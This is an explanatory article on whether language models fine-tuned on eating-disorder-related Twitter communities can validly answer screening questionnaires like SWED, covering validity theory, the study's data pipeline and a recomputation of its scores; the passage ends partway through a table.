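# Using a language model to answer psychological questionnaires for a social group, and whether the answers are valid

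## Screening questionnaires, validity and simulated respondents

Psychologists use questionnaires to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as how depressed a person is or how much someone worries about weight. Since about 2022, researchers have also given questionnaires to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and treated the answers as those of a group of people. The group may be part of the electorate or an online community whose members nobody has interviewed. A model used this way is called a simulated respondent.

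Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*, trained a model on tweets from a community that promotes eating disorders, then asked it, "How afraid are you of gaining 3 pounds?" The five possible answers ranged from "not afraid" to "terrified". The researchers collected fifty responses and kept the most common one, "moderately afraid". The model has no body, but Chu and colleagues read its answer as a sign of what the people who wrote the tweets believe. Another of their models, trained on tweets by users who attack the same community, gave the same most common answer. Can such an answer measure a community, and what evidence would justify trusting it?

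### From answers to a risk score

The question about three pounds comes from the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener (SWED), a short screening questionnaire that flags people who may have a disorder and need a fuller assessment. A clinician makes any diagnosis afterwards, usually in an interview.

Five SWED questions make up the Weight Concerns Scale (WCS), which covers worry about weight and shape, fear of gaining weight, dieting history, the importance of weight and feelings of fatness. The scorer converts each answer to a number from 0 to 100 and averages the five. On a question with five evenly spaced options, "moderately afraid" scores 50. Two people can get the same average for different reasons, one because of constant dieting and the other because of fear. SWED also has warning signs that are separate from the average. In the scoring that Chu and colleagues used,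 one of these is being at least moderately afraid of gaining three pounds.

A screening questionnaire counts a person as at risk if they score at or above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, researchers give the questionnaire to people whose condition they also establish through a criterion, an independent measure such as a clinical interview. They can then calculate the questionnaire's sensitivity, the share of people with the disorder whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disorder whom it doesn't flag. A lower cut-off flags more people with the disorder but also more people without it, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

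Even a good instrument produces many false alarms when the disorder is uncommon. Take 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disorder (a prevalence of 10%), and an instrument with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8. It flags 90 of the 100 who have the disorder. It also flags 180 of the 900 who do not. That makes 270 flagged people, and only 90 of them, one in three, have the disorder. In general:

share of flagged people with the disorder = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

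If prevalence drops to 2%, the same instrument flags 214 people in 1,000, of whom 18, or about one in twelve, have the disorder. A flagged person is therefore less likely to have the disorder in a general student survey than in a clinic's waiting room. The share of people flagged also does not equal the share who have the disorder. In the first example, the instrument flags 27% of a population in which 10% have it.

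These calculations count people whose condition a clinician could in principle establish. A model trained on tweets has no such condition, so an interview could not show whether SWED flagged it correctly. Any sensitivity and specificity researchers have measured for SWED in people therefore do not apply to the model.

### Validity and reliability

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidance on testing in the United States, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A questionnaire can support one interpretation well and another hardly at all, so the phrase "validated questionnaire" is misleading when it suggests that validity belongs to the questions themselves. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National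 Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish the Standards together. The current edition dates from 2014, and a revision was on track for public comment in early fall 2026, according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026).

AERA, APA and NCME group the evidence for an interpretation of test scores under five sources. One is content, meaning whether the questions cover what they should. Experts on eating disorders can judge this for SWED by reading it, and their judgment of the wording still applies when a model answers. Another is response processes, meaning how respondents arrive at their answers. A woman who ticks "very afraid" has presumably consulted her own feelings about her weight, whereas a model computes which option is most probable given the preceding text. Of the five kinds of evidence, this one therefore transfers worst from people to models.

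The third source of evidence is internal structure, or whether the items vary together as theory predicts. Studies of factor structure (the pattern in which items vary together) and measurement invariance (whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in two groups) provide this evidence. The fourth source is relations to other variables. Scores should agree with a criterion and with other measures of the same thing, and agree less with measures of something else. The Weight Concerns Scale has good evidence of this fourth kind in people. Chu and colleagues cite longitudinal studies in which high scores predicted the later onset of eating disorders. Those studies support a forecast about the person who answers the questions. Reading a model's score as the condition of a community is a new interpretation that those studies did not test.

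Consequences are the fifth source of validity evidence. If a platform restricts a forum because of its score, the effects on members matter to any decision about using the score. According to AERA, APA and NCME, those effects count against validity only when they result from a fault in the measurement, for example if the score partly reflects something other than the disorder.

Not every use requires all five, but strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not make up for a lack of evidence for another. Under the same guidance, anyone who uses a test in a way its developers did not support is responsible for providing evidence to justify that use. For a simulated respondent, this responsibility falls to the researchers who gave the questionnaire to the model.

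Reliability, the consistency of a score across items or repeated measurements, is separate from validity and easier to establish. Researchers estimate it by testing people again after a short interval, or by checking whether different parts of a questionnaire agree. In classical test theory, reliability is the ratio of the variance in people's true scores to the variance in their observed scores. Low reliability limits a score's usefulness, since a score that varies largely at random cannot predict much. High reliability shows only that the random error is small. The score can still be consistently wrong, like the reading from a bathroom scale that always shows five pounds too many.

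Repeated answers from a model can easily lead to this confusion. If forty-eight of fifty runs gave "moderately afraid", that would usefully show that the model's output hardly varies. But because the answers all come from one model rather than from different members of a community, we could not infer from their agreement how much the members differ or whether "moderately afraid" describes them.

### Prompting a persona and training on posts

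A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" the more likely word. Persona prompting works the same way. The researcher puts a description of a person before the question, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and this shifts the probabilities of the answers without changing the model itself.

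Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new text, here a community's posts, and adjusts the model's internal parameters so that it writes more like the community's members. The result is a community-aligned model. The prompt doesn't have to describe anyone. Chu and colleagues gave their model the SWED question and an instruction to reply with a letter or a number.

Persona prompts and fine-tuning draw on different material. A persona prompt relies on whatever the model's general training text contained about a kind of person, including what outsiders have written. It also needs a group that a researcher can describe in a sentence or two, which is difficult for a cluster of Twitter accounts defined by who retweets whom. Fine-tuning uses the members' own words, but only the words of those who post, on the subjects they choose to post about. Whether a persona-prompted model matches real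 Republicans therefore does not show whether a model fine-tuned on a community's posts would match its members. Most of the validity research so far has tested persona prompts.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes "digital twins", a more recent and detailed kind of persona prompt that researchers fill with one person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. In one study the paper reviews, simulations built from interviews with about 1,000 people predicted those people's answers to a long-running American social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The study measured accuracy against people's own consistency because they do not always give the same answer twice. This comparison also required each person's real answers.

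### The first simulated samples

Researchers developed the idea of simulating respondents in 2022, by prompting language models with personas. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2022) describes versions of classic experiments run on simulated participants who differed only in surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx). Larger models generally gave more faithful results. A few weeks later, Argyle and colleagues proposed "silicon samples". They wrote a first-person backstory for each of thousands of real survey participants, based on that person's demographic answers, and had GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, respond in the person's place.

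Their best-known test concerned votes. Backstories drawn from the American National Election Studies gave up to ten facts about each participant, including race, age, church attendance and party identification. The researchers then measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name after words such as "In 2016, I voted for". Across the whole sample, the tetrachoric correlation (a measure for pairs of yes-or-no variables) between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. It was 0.99 or higher for strong partisans, but 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in the three elections for independents who leaned to neither party.

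That pattern suggests that much of the model's accuracy came from party identification. The vote of someone described as a strong Republican is not hard to guess, and the model did worst when the backstory gave the least information about how the person would vote. Argyle and colleagues also compared the associations among a dozen survey answers in simulated and human data, and found that their strength differed little on average. In another test, 2,873 people judged whether short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans were written by humans. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans. This is limited evidence of validity, because a plausible list can still misstate how common an opinion is. Argyle and colleagues' evidence came from American politics, and they themselves asked for evidence in each new domain before anyone relies on a model there.

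The next year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) reported the first large mismatch in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared the distribution of each model's answers with those of the American public and 60 demographic groups. For each question, they computed the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement, in steps along the answer scale, needed to turn one distribution into the other. They divided this by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, the score is 0.67 when the model always picks the second and 0 when it always picks the fourth.

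On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Most models moved modestly closer to a group's views when told to answer for that group, but this resolved none of the mismatches found without the instruction. Every model poorly represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons, among others. The answers also varied too little. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, and no large group of real voters is likely to be that uniform.

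These findings are compatible with those of Argyle and colleagues. Predicting a vote between two candidates, when the prompt already gives the voter's party, is easier than reproducing the full spread of opinion on more than a thousand questions. The models also differed, and several that Santurkar and colleagues tested had been further trained on human feedback, which seemed to widen the gap between their answers and the public's. All of these models are now several generations old, but later results are also mixed. Hullman and colleagues report that in a set of 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so the first figure alone would make the simulation look more accurate than it is.

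### Why researchers want them

The plainest reason to use a model is cost. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 generating the word lists, and a model can answer a long questionnaire without fatigue. Another reason is stigma. People may understate an eating disorder in a survey, and Chu and colleagues argue that text written for other purposes avoids some of that bias. But such text may introduce a different bias, because people also write tweets for an audience, and people in a forum that celebrates thinness may feel pressure to overstate a disorder.

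The third reason is that some groups are hard to reach. Members of a pro-eating-disorder community are hard to recruit, and Chu and colleagues call screening them individually impractical and potentially unethical. Hullman and colleagues list similar hopes for studying elites, small minorities and even people of the past. They explain that researchers usually justify a simulation by showing that it matched people in some related setting, then apply it where no human answers exist. A match in the first setting cannot rule out systematic error in the second. Simulated respondents are more attractive when a group is hard to reach, but there are then fewer real answers to check them against.

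## Building a model from a community's posts

Chu and colleagues built a community-aligned model for each of six groups of Twitter users who discussed eating disorders, dieting or body image. At every step, the researchers chose which people and which words to keep, and those choices determined whose writing each model imitated.

### Finding communities on Twitter

Chu and colleagues started with a keyword search, which returned 2.6 million tweets posted by 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023. Some keywords, such as "thinspo" (images or text meant to inspire extreme thinness) and "proana" (pro-anorexia), came from earlier research on posts that promote eating disorders. Others covered dieting, weight-loss drugs and criticism of diet culture. A keyword search misses people who only read posts. It also misses members who avoid the listed words, and these communities often use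 misspellings and code words to get around moderators. The list included "m34nspo", a disguised form of "meanspo" (insults intended as motivation), but researchers can only search for disguises they already know.

Next, the researchers drew a network in which each user was a point and a line joined two users when one had retweeted the other. To divide it into clusters they used the Louvain method, which looks for groups with more internal lines than chance would produce. The method scores each possible division by its modularity:

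modularity = sum over all groups of [share of all lines that fall inside the group − (group's share of all line ends)²]

The squared term is the share of lines that would fall inside the group if every user kept the same number of lines but the lines joined users at random. The method starts with each user in a separate group and moves users, one at a time, to whichever neighboring group raises the score most. When no move raises the score, it treats each group as a single point and starts again. The resulting groups are sets of accounts that retweet each other, so they leave out people who read those tweets every day but never retweet any.

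Chu, He and colleagues found 402 clusters, according to an earlier version of the study, *How Effective Are Large Language Models in Community Diagnosis?* (2024). They kept the 20 largest, which held 71% of the tweets but only 40% of the users. The roughly 335,000 excluded users averaged two tweets each in the collection, compared with more than eight for those who remained.

The researchers gave 200 random posts from each cluster to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked for a one-sentence summary. Different samples from the same cluster produced similar summaries. The researchers then merged clusters with similar themes into six communities, which they named pro-eating disorder, anti-eating disorder, keto and diet, body image, healthy lifestyle and weight loss, and weight-loss drugs. They set aside three clusters as irrelevant, including one with only 3,682 users but about 261,000 tweets, the second-most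 of any cluster. Because the names and the models come from the same tweets, a high risk score for the "pro-eating disorder" model partly repeats the information in its name.

The pro-eating-disorder community combines four clusters with 84,760 users in total. The 14,722 users in two of these clusters posted in Spanish and Portuguese. Similar content and many retweets between the clusters supported merging them. But a single score then represents users in three languages, and the study did not check whether they share the same attitudes to weight.

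### Turning tweets into training examples

Chu and colleagues then removed links, mentions of other users, hashtags and emojis, and discarded all retweets and replies. Members often use replies to comfort, advise or contradict each other, so the models learned from standalone posts rather than conversations. The researchers had used retweets to define the communities, but they did not use the retweeted messages as evidence of what members thought. The anti-eating-disorder cluster had 21,887 users and almost 33,000 tweets, but only about 2,900 of those tweets reached the training set, so more than 85% of the users contributed nothing to the cluster's model.

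Removing the hashtags also removed much of the communities' own vocabulary. Among the 10,000 tweets used to train the pro-eating-disorder model, 20 mention "thinspo", one mentions binge eating, and none mentions anorexia, bulimia or purging. "Thinspo" is more common in the anti-eating-disorder tweets, where it appears in 24 out of 2,900. None of the 10,000 tweets for the weight-loss-drug community contains "Ozempic" or "Wegovy", although GPT-4's summary described Ozempic as the community's main subject.

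Another filter favored ordinary language. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, gave each tweet a perplexity score, which is high when the model finds the words hard to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(average log probability of the words)]

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Chu and colleagues treated low perplexity as a sign of quality and kept the lowest-scoring tweets, up to 10,000 per community. This should remove garbled text, but also slang, code words and probably most of the Spanish and Portuguese. The two foreign-language clusters may therefore add to the size of the pro-eating-disorder community while contributing almost nothing to its model.

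The limit affected only four of the six communities. The body image and anti-eating-disorder communities had fewer than 10,000 original tweets, so the researchers kept them all. Any comparison between the pro- and anti-eating-disorder models therefore also reflects a difference in selection, since only the pro-eating-disorder model was trained on just its community's most predictable tweets. Because each tweet has one author, at most 10,000 of the 84,760 users in the pro-eating-disorder community can have written anything in its training set. The true number is probably much lower, since some people tweet far more than others.

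Chat models learn from pairs of instructions and responses. Chu and colleagues used each tweet, word for word, as a response and paired it with an instruction drawn at random from a list of 20, such as "What would you tweet?" or "Tweet something." They added 52,000 pairs from Alpaca, a Stanford collection of general tasks and answers, so that the models could still do things other than write tweets. Tweets made up 16% of the training examples for the largest communities and about 5% for the anti-eating-disorder community.

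With these examples the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3, an open model from Meta, which took about three hours per community. For each pair, the training reduces the following quantity, which makes the response more probable:

loss = −(sum of log p(word | instruction, preceding words) over all words in the response)

Each tweet influences the model roughly equally, so a user with 100 tweets in the set affects it about 100 times as much as a user with one. Because the tweets carry no names, the model has little opportunity to learn which attitudes occur together in the same person, although it can learn which are common across the tweets.

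Other researchers have tried to include members who do not post, by using votes. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of comments from Reddit's topic forums, called subreddits. In each pair, the later comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one, despite having had less time to collect them. They then trained models to prefer the more popular comment, with the subreddit's name in the prompt. Human judges preferred these models' answers to those of models trained without the name. But knowing the community helped only a little in a preliminary test of predicting which of two comments had won more votes. In political subreddits, the model was right 63.4% of the time without the name and 64.2% with it.

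Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, used no labeled pairs. Their method represents texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then finds the replies that a community accepted in similar discussions. The more densely those replies surround a new reply, the higher the method scores its acceptability. Gerard and Volkova applied it to eating disorder support forums, among others. They caution that acceptance is not endorsement, and that it reflects the values of "those who are most able or willing to participate". Votes and moderation do include some people who never write, but a vote for someone else's comment reveals little about the voter's own eating.

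### Does the model write like its community?

To see whether fine-tuning had worked, Chu and colleagues had each model write 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics, including fasting, purging and body dysmorphia. They removed duplicates, incoherent tweets and any that overlapped heavily with a training tweet, then sampled 6,000 per community. For comparison, they used Llama-3 without fine-tuning and gave it a prompt containing 250 of the community's tweets and an instruction to learn the community's mindset and speak like a member. This baseline resembles a persona-prompted model, but with examples instead of a description. It was at a disadvantage because the researchers cut each example after 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words.

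In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on real tweets to identify which of the six communities a tweet came from. It was right for 74% of real tweets it had not seen before. On tweets from the fine-tuned models, its F1 score was 0.53, compared with 0.40 on tweets from the baseline. F1 combines two rates: the share of tweets assigned to a community that belong to it, and the share of the community's tweets that the classifier finds. Random guessing among six communities would score about 0.17. The score of 0.53 is respectable because all six models wrote about the same 27 topics, so the classifier could not rely on subject matter alone. But it is further from the result for real tweets than from the baseline.

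Another test measured the distance between the real and generated tweets as a whole. BERTweet converted each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers summarized each collection by the average of those lists (μ) and by how the numbers vary together (Σ). The Fréchet distance combines the differences in both:

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

Identical collections have a distance of 0. The fine-tuned models came closer to the real tweets in five communities out of six:

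| Community | Baseline's distance from real tweets | Fine-tuned model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating disorder | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Anti-eating disorder | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 |

For the weight-loss-drug community, fine-tuning more than doubled the distance. Chu and colleagues do not explain why. The generated tweets had to cover topics that the real ones seldom mention, which could increase the distance, but the generated tweets for the other communities had to do this too.

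The researchers also used software to rate the tweets for eleven emotions and for toxicity. On both measures, the fine-tuned models' tweets were closer to the real ones than the baseline's were in most communities. The most toxic tweets came from the anti-eating-disorder community, whose users are hostile to people who promote eating disorders, so tone is a poor indicator of eating disorder risk.

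The clearest result came from human judgment. An annotator familiar with eating disorder content on social media compared 300 pairs of tweets, each with one from a fine-tuned model and one from the baseline. The annotator chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match for the community in 248 pairs (83%), using criteria that included in-group language, typical themes, capitalization and coherence. This was one person's judgment, and it shows only that fine-tuning beat the baseline. Because both tweets in each pair were generated, the test could not show whether an expert would mistake the model's tweets for a community member's.

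The test closest to the purpose of screening concerned harm. Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders read 360 tweets, with equal numbers from members, fine-tuned models and the baseline, and marked those that promoted or glorified unhealthy dieting or treated bodies as objects. Their agreement on whether a tweet was harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.453:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

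They achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance, and both assigned the same category of harm to only 41 tweets. Chu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models reproduced the real distribution of harm better than the baseline did. However, 41 tweets spread over six communities and three sources average about two per combination, too few to support that conclusion for any one community.

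These results also depend on the study's design. In the earlier version, Chu and colleagues named the community in every instruction and gave the baseline only a name and a short description, with no example tweets. Fine-tuning looked far better in that version. The classifier was right for 81% of the fine-tuned models' tweets and 27% of the baseline's, and the annotator preferred the fine-tuned model in 274 of 300 pairs. The fine-tuned model for weight-loss drugs had a Fréchet distance of 0.40, one of the lowest, compared with 1.99 in the later version. Much of the original advantage seems to have come from a weak baseline and from prompts that named the community.

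Users can also resemble one another in different ways, so the communities depend on how users are grouped. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 112 subreddits related to urban well-being and sorted 301,429 users into communities in five ways: by the subreddit where each user was most active, by the subreddits users had in common, by how similar their writing was, by shared subreddits and similar writing combined, and by who replied to whom. These methods produced quite different communities. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), agreement between the grouping by replies and the grouping by subreddit was only 0.33. Chu and colleagues grouped users by retweets, and another method could have produced different communities with different scores.

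Ghaffari and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on each grouping, with the community's name in the prompt, and found a trade-off between how recognizable the text was and how closely it resembled real comments. The model based on subreddits wrote the most recognizable text. A classifier identified the right community out of ten with an F1 of 0.26, compared with about 0.10 by chance. But the model's text was the least like real comments overall, scoring 0.08 on MAUVE, a measure on which 1 is best. The model based on similar writing showed the reverse, with an F1 of 0.13 and a MAUVE score of 0.21. A model can apparently become easier to recognize by overusing a community's typical expressions, so a good result from an origin classifier is weak evidence that the model represents the community accurately.

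### Writing like a group and answering like it

All these tests compare generated text with real text, whereas screening depends on answers to questions. Chu and colleagues write that the resemblance results motivated them to give the models a questionnaire. This is partly reasonable, because people's attitudes affect what they write, and the models produced recognizable tweets even on topics that had hardly appeared in their training tweets. But Llama-3's training already covered purging and anorexia before anyone fine-tuned it. The pro-eating-disorder model's tweets about purging may therefore combine that general knowledge with the community's style. The training set has no real tweets about purging for comparison, so the tests could show that the style carried over but not that the content was right. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' predictions on unfamiliar topics may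 not match what members would say.

For example, in one tweet used to train the anti-eating-disorder model, the writer warns people on "edtwt" (eating disorder Twitter) not to follow the writer's account. A model can learn from many such tweets to sound hostile to edtwt, and a classifier can learn to recognize the hostility. But the questionnaire asks how afraid the respondent is of gaining three pounds. The writer may have recovered from an eating disorder, still have one, or never have had one, and the tweet doesn't show which. The model must still choose an answer, and it can draw on other tweets, the Alpaca examples, and Llama-3's original training. This may be why the pro- and anti-eating-disorder models gave the same most common answer to that question, even though their tweets differ so much.

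The format of the questions adds to the uncertainty, because none of the community's training examples shows a member choosing from a list of options. The model learned to do that from the rest of its training, which has nothing to do with the community. The questionnaire also asks about private behavior, such as vomiting or taking laxatives in the past three months, which members may not describe truthfully in tweets. Resemblance in writing is therefore not sufficient for accurate answers. It isn't necessary either, since a model could answer just as members would and still do badly on the resemblance tests, for example because it wrote in standard English with capital letters.

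An older design avoids part of this difficulty by never asking the model a question. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one on 4.76 million tweets from Republicans and the other on 4.76 million from Democrats. They identified partisans by the accounts each user followed. A Republican, for example, followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. About three quarters of the initial million users fitted neither definition, so the sample excluded most people with mixed or weak political interests.

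To measure an attitude, Jiang and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Joe Biden is the", and generated 1,000 endings. A classifier rated each ending as negative, neutral or positive, and the average served as the community's attitude. The models were trained to write tweets, so this task matched their training. They predicted very well which party's supporters gave a person or group higher ratings in a national survey, but a keyword search of the original tweets did almost as well. The similar results are less surprising given that 65% of the Republican model's generated tweets and 70% of the Democratic model's already appeared in the training data. Such a model can largely repeat what users have written about well-known politicians, whom they mention constantly, but it has far less to repeat on questions they rarely discuss.

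He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Community-Cross-Instruct*, trained models more directly, on questions and answers. They worked with five political and three diet subreddits, including r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders. After sorting the comments by topic, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 comments on the same topic from each forum. They asked it to write three open-ended and two multiple-choice questions that would highlight differences between the forums, and to answer each question as each forum's members would. They instructed it to rely on the comments and not on prior knowledge of the forums. They then trained Llama-3.1 and GPT-3.5 on the open-ended questions and answers, and tested them on the multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4o's answers as the answer key.

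Each question had four options, so guessing would match the answer key 25% of the time. The fine-tuned Llama model matched it on 69% of the diet questions and 60% of the political ones. Llama without fine-tuning matched it on 66% and 62% when the prompt simply named the subreddit. On topics that the researchers had left out of the training data, the fine-tuned model fell to 61% and 56%, while the model given only the subreddit's name scored 59% and 55%. In this study, the community-aligned model was hardly more accurate than the persona-prompted one. Some questions also required little knowledge of the community. For example, most models would probably choose "0.5 to 2 pounds" as a realistic rate of weekly weight loss for any forum.

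The answer key is a more serious weakness. GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the key, so a model could score well by learning how GPT-4o summarizes a forum. He and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. To check part of the key, they had people read the forums' posts and answer a sample of the questions. Their answers matched GPT-4o's on 55% to 75% of the political questions, depending on the forum, and on five of ten questions for r/EDAnonymous. Ten questions are too few for a precise figure, but if the key is wrong on anywhere near half the questions, the fine-tuned Llama model's 72% agreement with it on r/EDAnonymous is little evidence of how well the model represents the forum.

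Even the human check relied on reading posts. He and colleagues tried to get members' own answers by posting the survey questions in the subreddits, but moderators immediately removed the posts and banned the researchers' accounts from some of the forums. Their reaction is understandable, particularly in a support forum, but it left the study with no survey answers from members.

### Reacting to particular events

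Reddit comments allow another kind of check, because researchers can show a model the same news that members reacted to in public. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, collected 9,947 reactions from 207 subreddits to 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 in 2020, and had two of Google's Gemini models write a reaction to each article. The models were prompted rather than fine-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence about Chu and colleagues' method. One version of the prompt did not mention the community, another gave the subreddit's name, and a third added the subreddit's description of itself and told the model to reason step by step before writing. GPT-5 then labeled the tone of every real and simulated reaction, and the researchers grouped the tones into three attitudes: positive, negative, and neutral or mixed.

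Information about the community made the models better at reproducing which subreddits were more negative than others and which had more varied reactions, but it hardly improved their predictions of reactions to particular articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the real attitude 63% of the time without any information about the community, 62% with the name, and 60% with the description and reasoning. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59% without any information, 63% with the name, and 62% with the description and reasoning. There was not much room for improvement, since even the attitude of the most upvoted real comment matched the community's overall reaction only 68% of the time. But the information helped no more with specific tones, where the models had plenty of room to improve.

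A model's overall picture of a community can improve while its individual predictions get worse, as happened with sarcasm. About 22% of real reactions were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without knowing the community. When the model was given the description and reasoned step by step, its share fell to 22%, but the proportion of its reactions whose tone matched a real reaction to the same article also fell, from 36% to 31%. The model had learned roughly how much sarcasm to produce, but not what the communities were sarcastic about. Similarly, a model's average answer to a questionnaire could suit a community even if its answers about fasting or fear of weight gain did not.

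*VASTU* (2026) similarly reports that prompted models struggled to recognize what online communities value, in a task that involved predicting which comments a subreddit would upvote most. Wen and colleagues also found that the effect of extra information varied greatly between communities. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fullest prompt made tones more accurate in 71 subreddits and less accurate in 103. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the split was even, at 88 each. The researchers did not try to explain which kinds of community gained and which lost, so someone simulating a particular forum cannot tell from the average whether describing it to the model will help.

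## Giving the model an eating disorder screen and scoring its answers

Chu and colleagues gave each of their six community-aligned models part of the SWED questionnaire. They concluded that the pro-eating-disorder community had the highest risk and the anti-eating-disorder community the lowest. They also published each model's most common answer to every question they scored, so anyone can redo the scoring. Doing so gives exactly the published average scores, but two of the published yes-or-no results do not match the answers.

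### SWED's accuracy in people

SWED asks about height, weight, treatment, worry about weight and shape, and behaviors such as binge eating and vomiting. It combines the Weight Concerns Scale (WCS) with items from two other eating disorder questionnaires. *Exploring Social Media Recruitment Strategies and Preliminary Acceptability of an mHealth Tool* lists the results a person can get: possible anorexia, bulimia, binge eating disorder or purging disorder, a milder or unspecified disorder, high risk, or no disorder. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, has used SWED in a public online screening tool.

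Graham, Trockel and colleagues tested SWED on college-age women in *A screening tool for detecting eating disorder risk and diagnostic symptoms* (2019). The *IJED Screening Online Supplement*, a comparison of screening instruments, reports a sample of 549 women, a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.80. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* gives a sensitivity of 0.90 for anorexia but only 0.55 for purging disorder, in which people vomit or take laxatives without binge eating, so SWED misses nearly half of the people with purging disorder. *Prevalence, characteristics, and correlates of probable avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder* notes that Graham and colleagues did not test SWED for that disorder.

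The WCS is older than SWED, and people's scores on it are consistent. *Efficacy of a Parent-Based, Indicated Prevention for Anorexia Nervosa* cites a correlation of 0.95 between repeated tests with the German version. High scores are also somewhat predictive of later eating disorders. According to *Recruitment, adherence and attrition challenges in internet-based indicated prevention programs*, 10% of girls in the top quarter of scores went on to develop a full or milder eating disorder. This makes the scale useful for prevention programs, although most high-scoring girls did not develop a disorder.

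### How the models answered

Chu and colleagues asked each model one question at a time and kept the most common of its fifty replies to each. They scored nine items, made up of the five WCS questions and the four ways of controlling weight covered by one other question. Across six models, this reduced 2,700 replies to 54 letters.

The researchers did not score the questions about height, weight, treatment or binge eating. A scorer needs a person's weight to identify possible anorexia and an answer about binge eating to identify possible bulimia or binge eating disorder, so the shortened version cannot produce most of SWED's possible diagnoses. The published sensitivities and specificities are for the full questionnaire and would not apply to this version even if a person had answered it.

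Asking the questions separately also meant that a model could not see its other answers. A person who has just reported fasting will usually keep that in mind when answering the next question. But the model's seventeenth reply about fasting has no connection to its seventeenth reply about vomiting, so fifty replies to each question are not equivalent to fifty completed questionnaires.

### The four criteria and the published results

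Chu and colleagues took four criteria from a 2018 study of eating disorder screening at universities:

- C1 is the WCS score.
- C2 is true if the respondent's weight is "more important than most, but not all, things" in life, or the most important thing.
- C3 is true if the respondent is moderately afraid, very afraid or terrified of gaining three pounds.
- C4 is true if the respondent reports at least three of four behaviors in the past three months as a way of controlling weight: vomiting, using diuretics or laxatives, exercising excessively, and fasting for at least 24 hours.

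They published these results for the six models:

| Community | C1 (WCS score) | C2 (importance) | C3 (fear) | C4 (behaviors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating disorder | 45.0 | True | True | True |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | True | True | True |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | False | False | True |
| Body image | 15.0 | False | False | False |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | True | False | False |
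| Anti-eating disorder | 13.3 | False | False | False |

Chu and colleagues infer a lot from these differences. They suggest that the keto community "may serve as a gateway" to eating disorders, and that the healthy lifestyle community loses weight through healthy behaviors. The gateway idea would need evidence that people move from the keto community to an eating disorder community, or develop a disorder after joining, and one set of answers from a model cannot provide it.

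The criteria also overlap. The question about the importance of weight counts toward both C1 and C2, and the question about fear of gaining weight counts toward both C1 and C3. A high answer to either question therefore raises a model's average and may also trigger a warning sign. The pro-eating-disorder and keto models met C2 and C3 with the mildest answers that qualify, "more important than most" and "moderately afraid".

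### Redoing the scoring

Chu and colleagues do not give their formula for converting answers to the 0–100 scale, but even spacing reproduces all six of their averages:

item score = 100 × (position of the chosen option − 1) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The pro-eating-disorder model's most common answers were that it worried a little less than other people about weight and shape (25), was moderately afraid of gaining three pounds (50), had dieted about six months ago (33.3), considered weight more important than most things (66.7) and sometimes felt fat (50). These add up to 225, and dividing by five gives 45.0. The same calculation for every model gives:

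| Community | Worry | Fear of gaining | Last diet | Importance | Feeling fat | WCS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating disorder | 25 | 50 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50 | 45.0 |
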